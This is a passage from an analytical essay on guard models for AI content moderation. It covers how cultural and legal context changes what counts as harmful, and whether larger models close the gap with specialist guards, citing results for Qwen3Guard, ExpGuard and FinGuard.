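When the team counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as harmful, the guard model also flagged 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them about politics. In one, the user asks a chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine and what it means for Taiwan. The Taiwanese annotators considered this ordinary civic discussion, but the request would be sensitive in some other Mandarin-speaking places. Chu and colleagues also point out that a prompt about same-sex marriage may need different labels in Singapore and Taiwan.

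In such cases, people can agree on what a text means and still disagree about whether it's harmful. Better knowledge of slang wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Gambling is similar. Liu and colleagues count promoting it as a violation because Chinese law prohibits gambling, but a model trained on a lot of text from countries with legal betting may not flag it.

This complicates the common-sense view, which relies on knowledge that most adults share. Adults in one place may share a belief that adults elsewhere reject, and a model's pretraining data mixes their views in proportions that nobody chose for moderation. Guard training can replace that mixture with one group's judgments, which helps only if the guard's users share them. We can't tell whether Qwen3Guard's sensitivity to politics came from its pretraining or its guard labels. Existing benchmarks don't help much, since most safety datasets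 are in English and, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, most of the policies behind GuardSet-X are Western.

### Whether the boundary moves with scale

A defender of the common-sense view can reply that large models also learn specialist knowledge in pretraining. Few adults have read financial regulations, medical textbooks and extremist forums, but a model's pretraining data may include some of all three. A model's common sense would then cover more specialist knowledge as models grow, and a guard's advantage on specialist harms would shrink.

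In de Kock and colleagues' tests, larger models tended to recognise more slang than smaller ones. Without any rules, GPT-4o averaged 0.71 on the Chinese benchmark, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5 7B. Size helps guard models too. With the same specialist training, ExpGuard's F1 on prompts rose from 89.6 at 1.5 billion parameters to 95.3 at 14 billion. The technical terms in ExpGuard's test come from Wikipedia, so the larger models had probably learned more about them in pretraining.

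Dou and colleagues' result is the best evidence against the reply, because FinGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard, beat a model about 50 times its size. They say that large general-purpose models lack the grounding in regulations to tell a legitimate explanation from a violation. But making this distinction also takes judgment. The three experts initially agreed on only 86.9% of the labels, and the team discarded 30 items on which they still disagreed after discussion. FinGuard may have learned how these experts tend to decide such cases, which a larger model couldn't learn just by reading more regulations.

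Scale also can't supply information that didn't exist or wasn't public when the model was trained, such as a slur invented on a forum last week or a bank's internal rule. A general-purpose model and a guard model would both need to get it from the prompt or further training.
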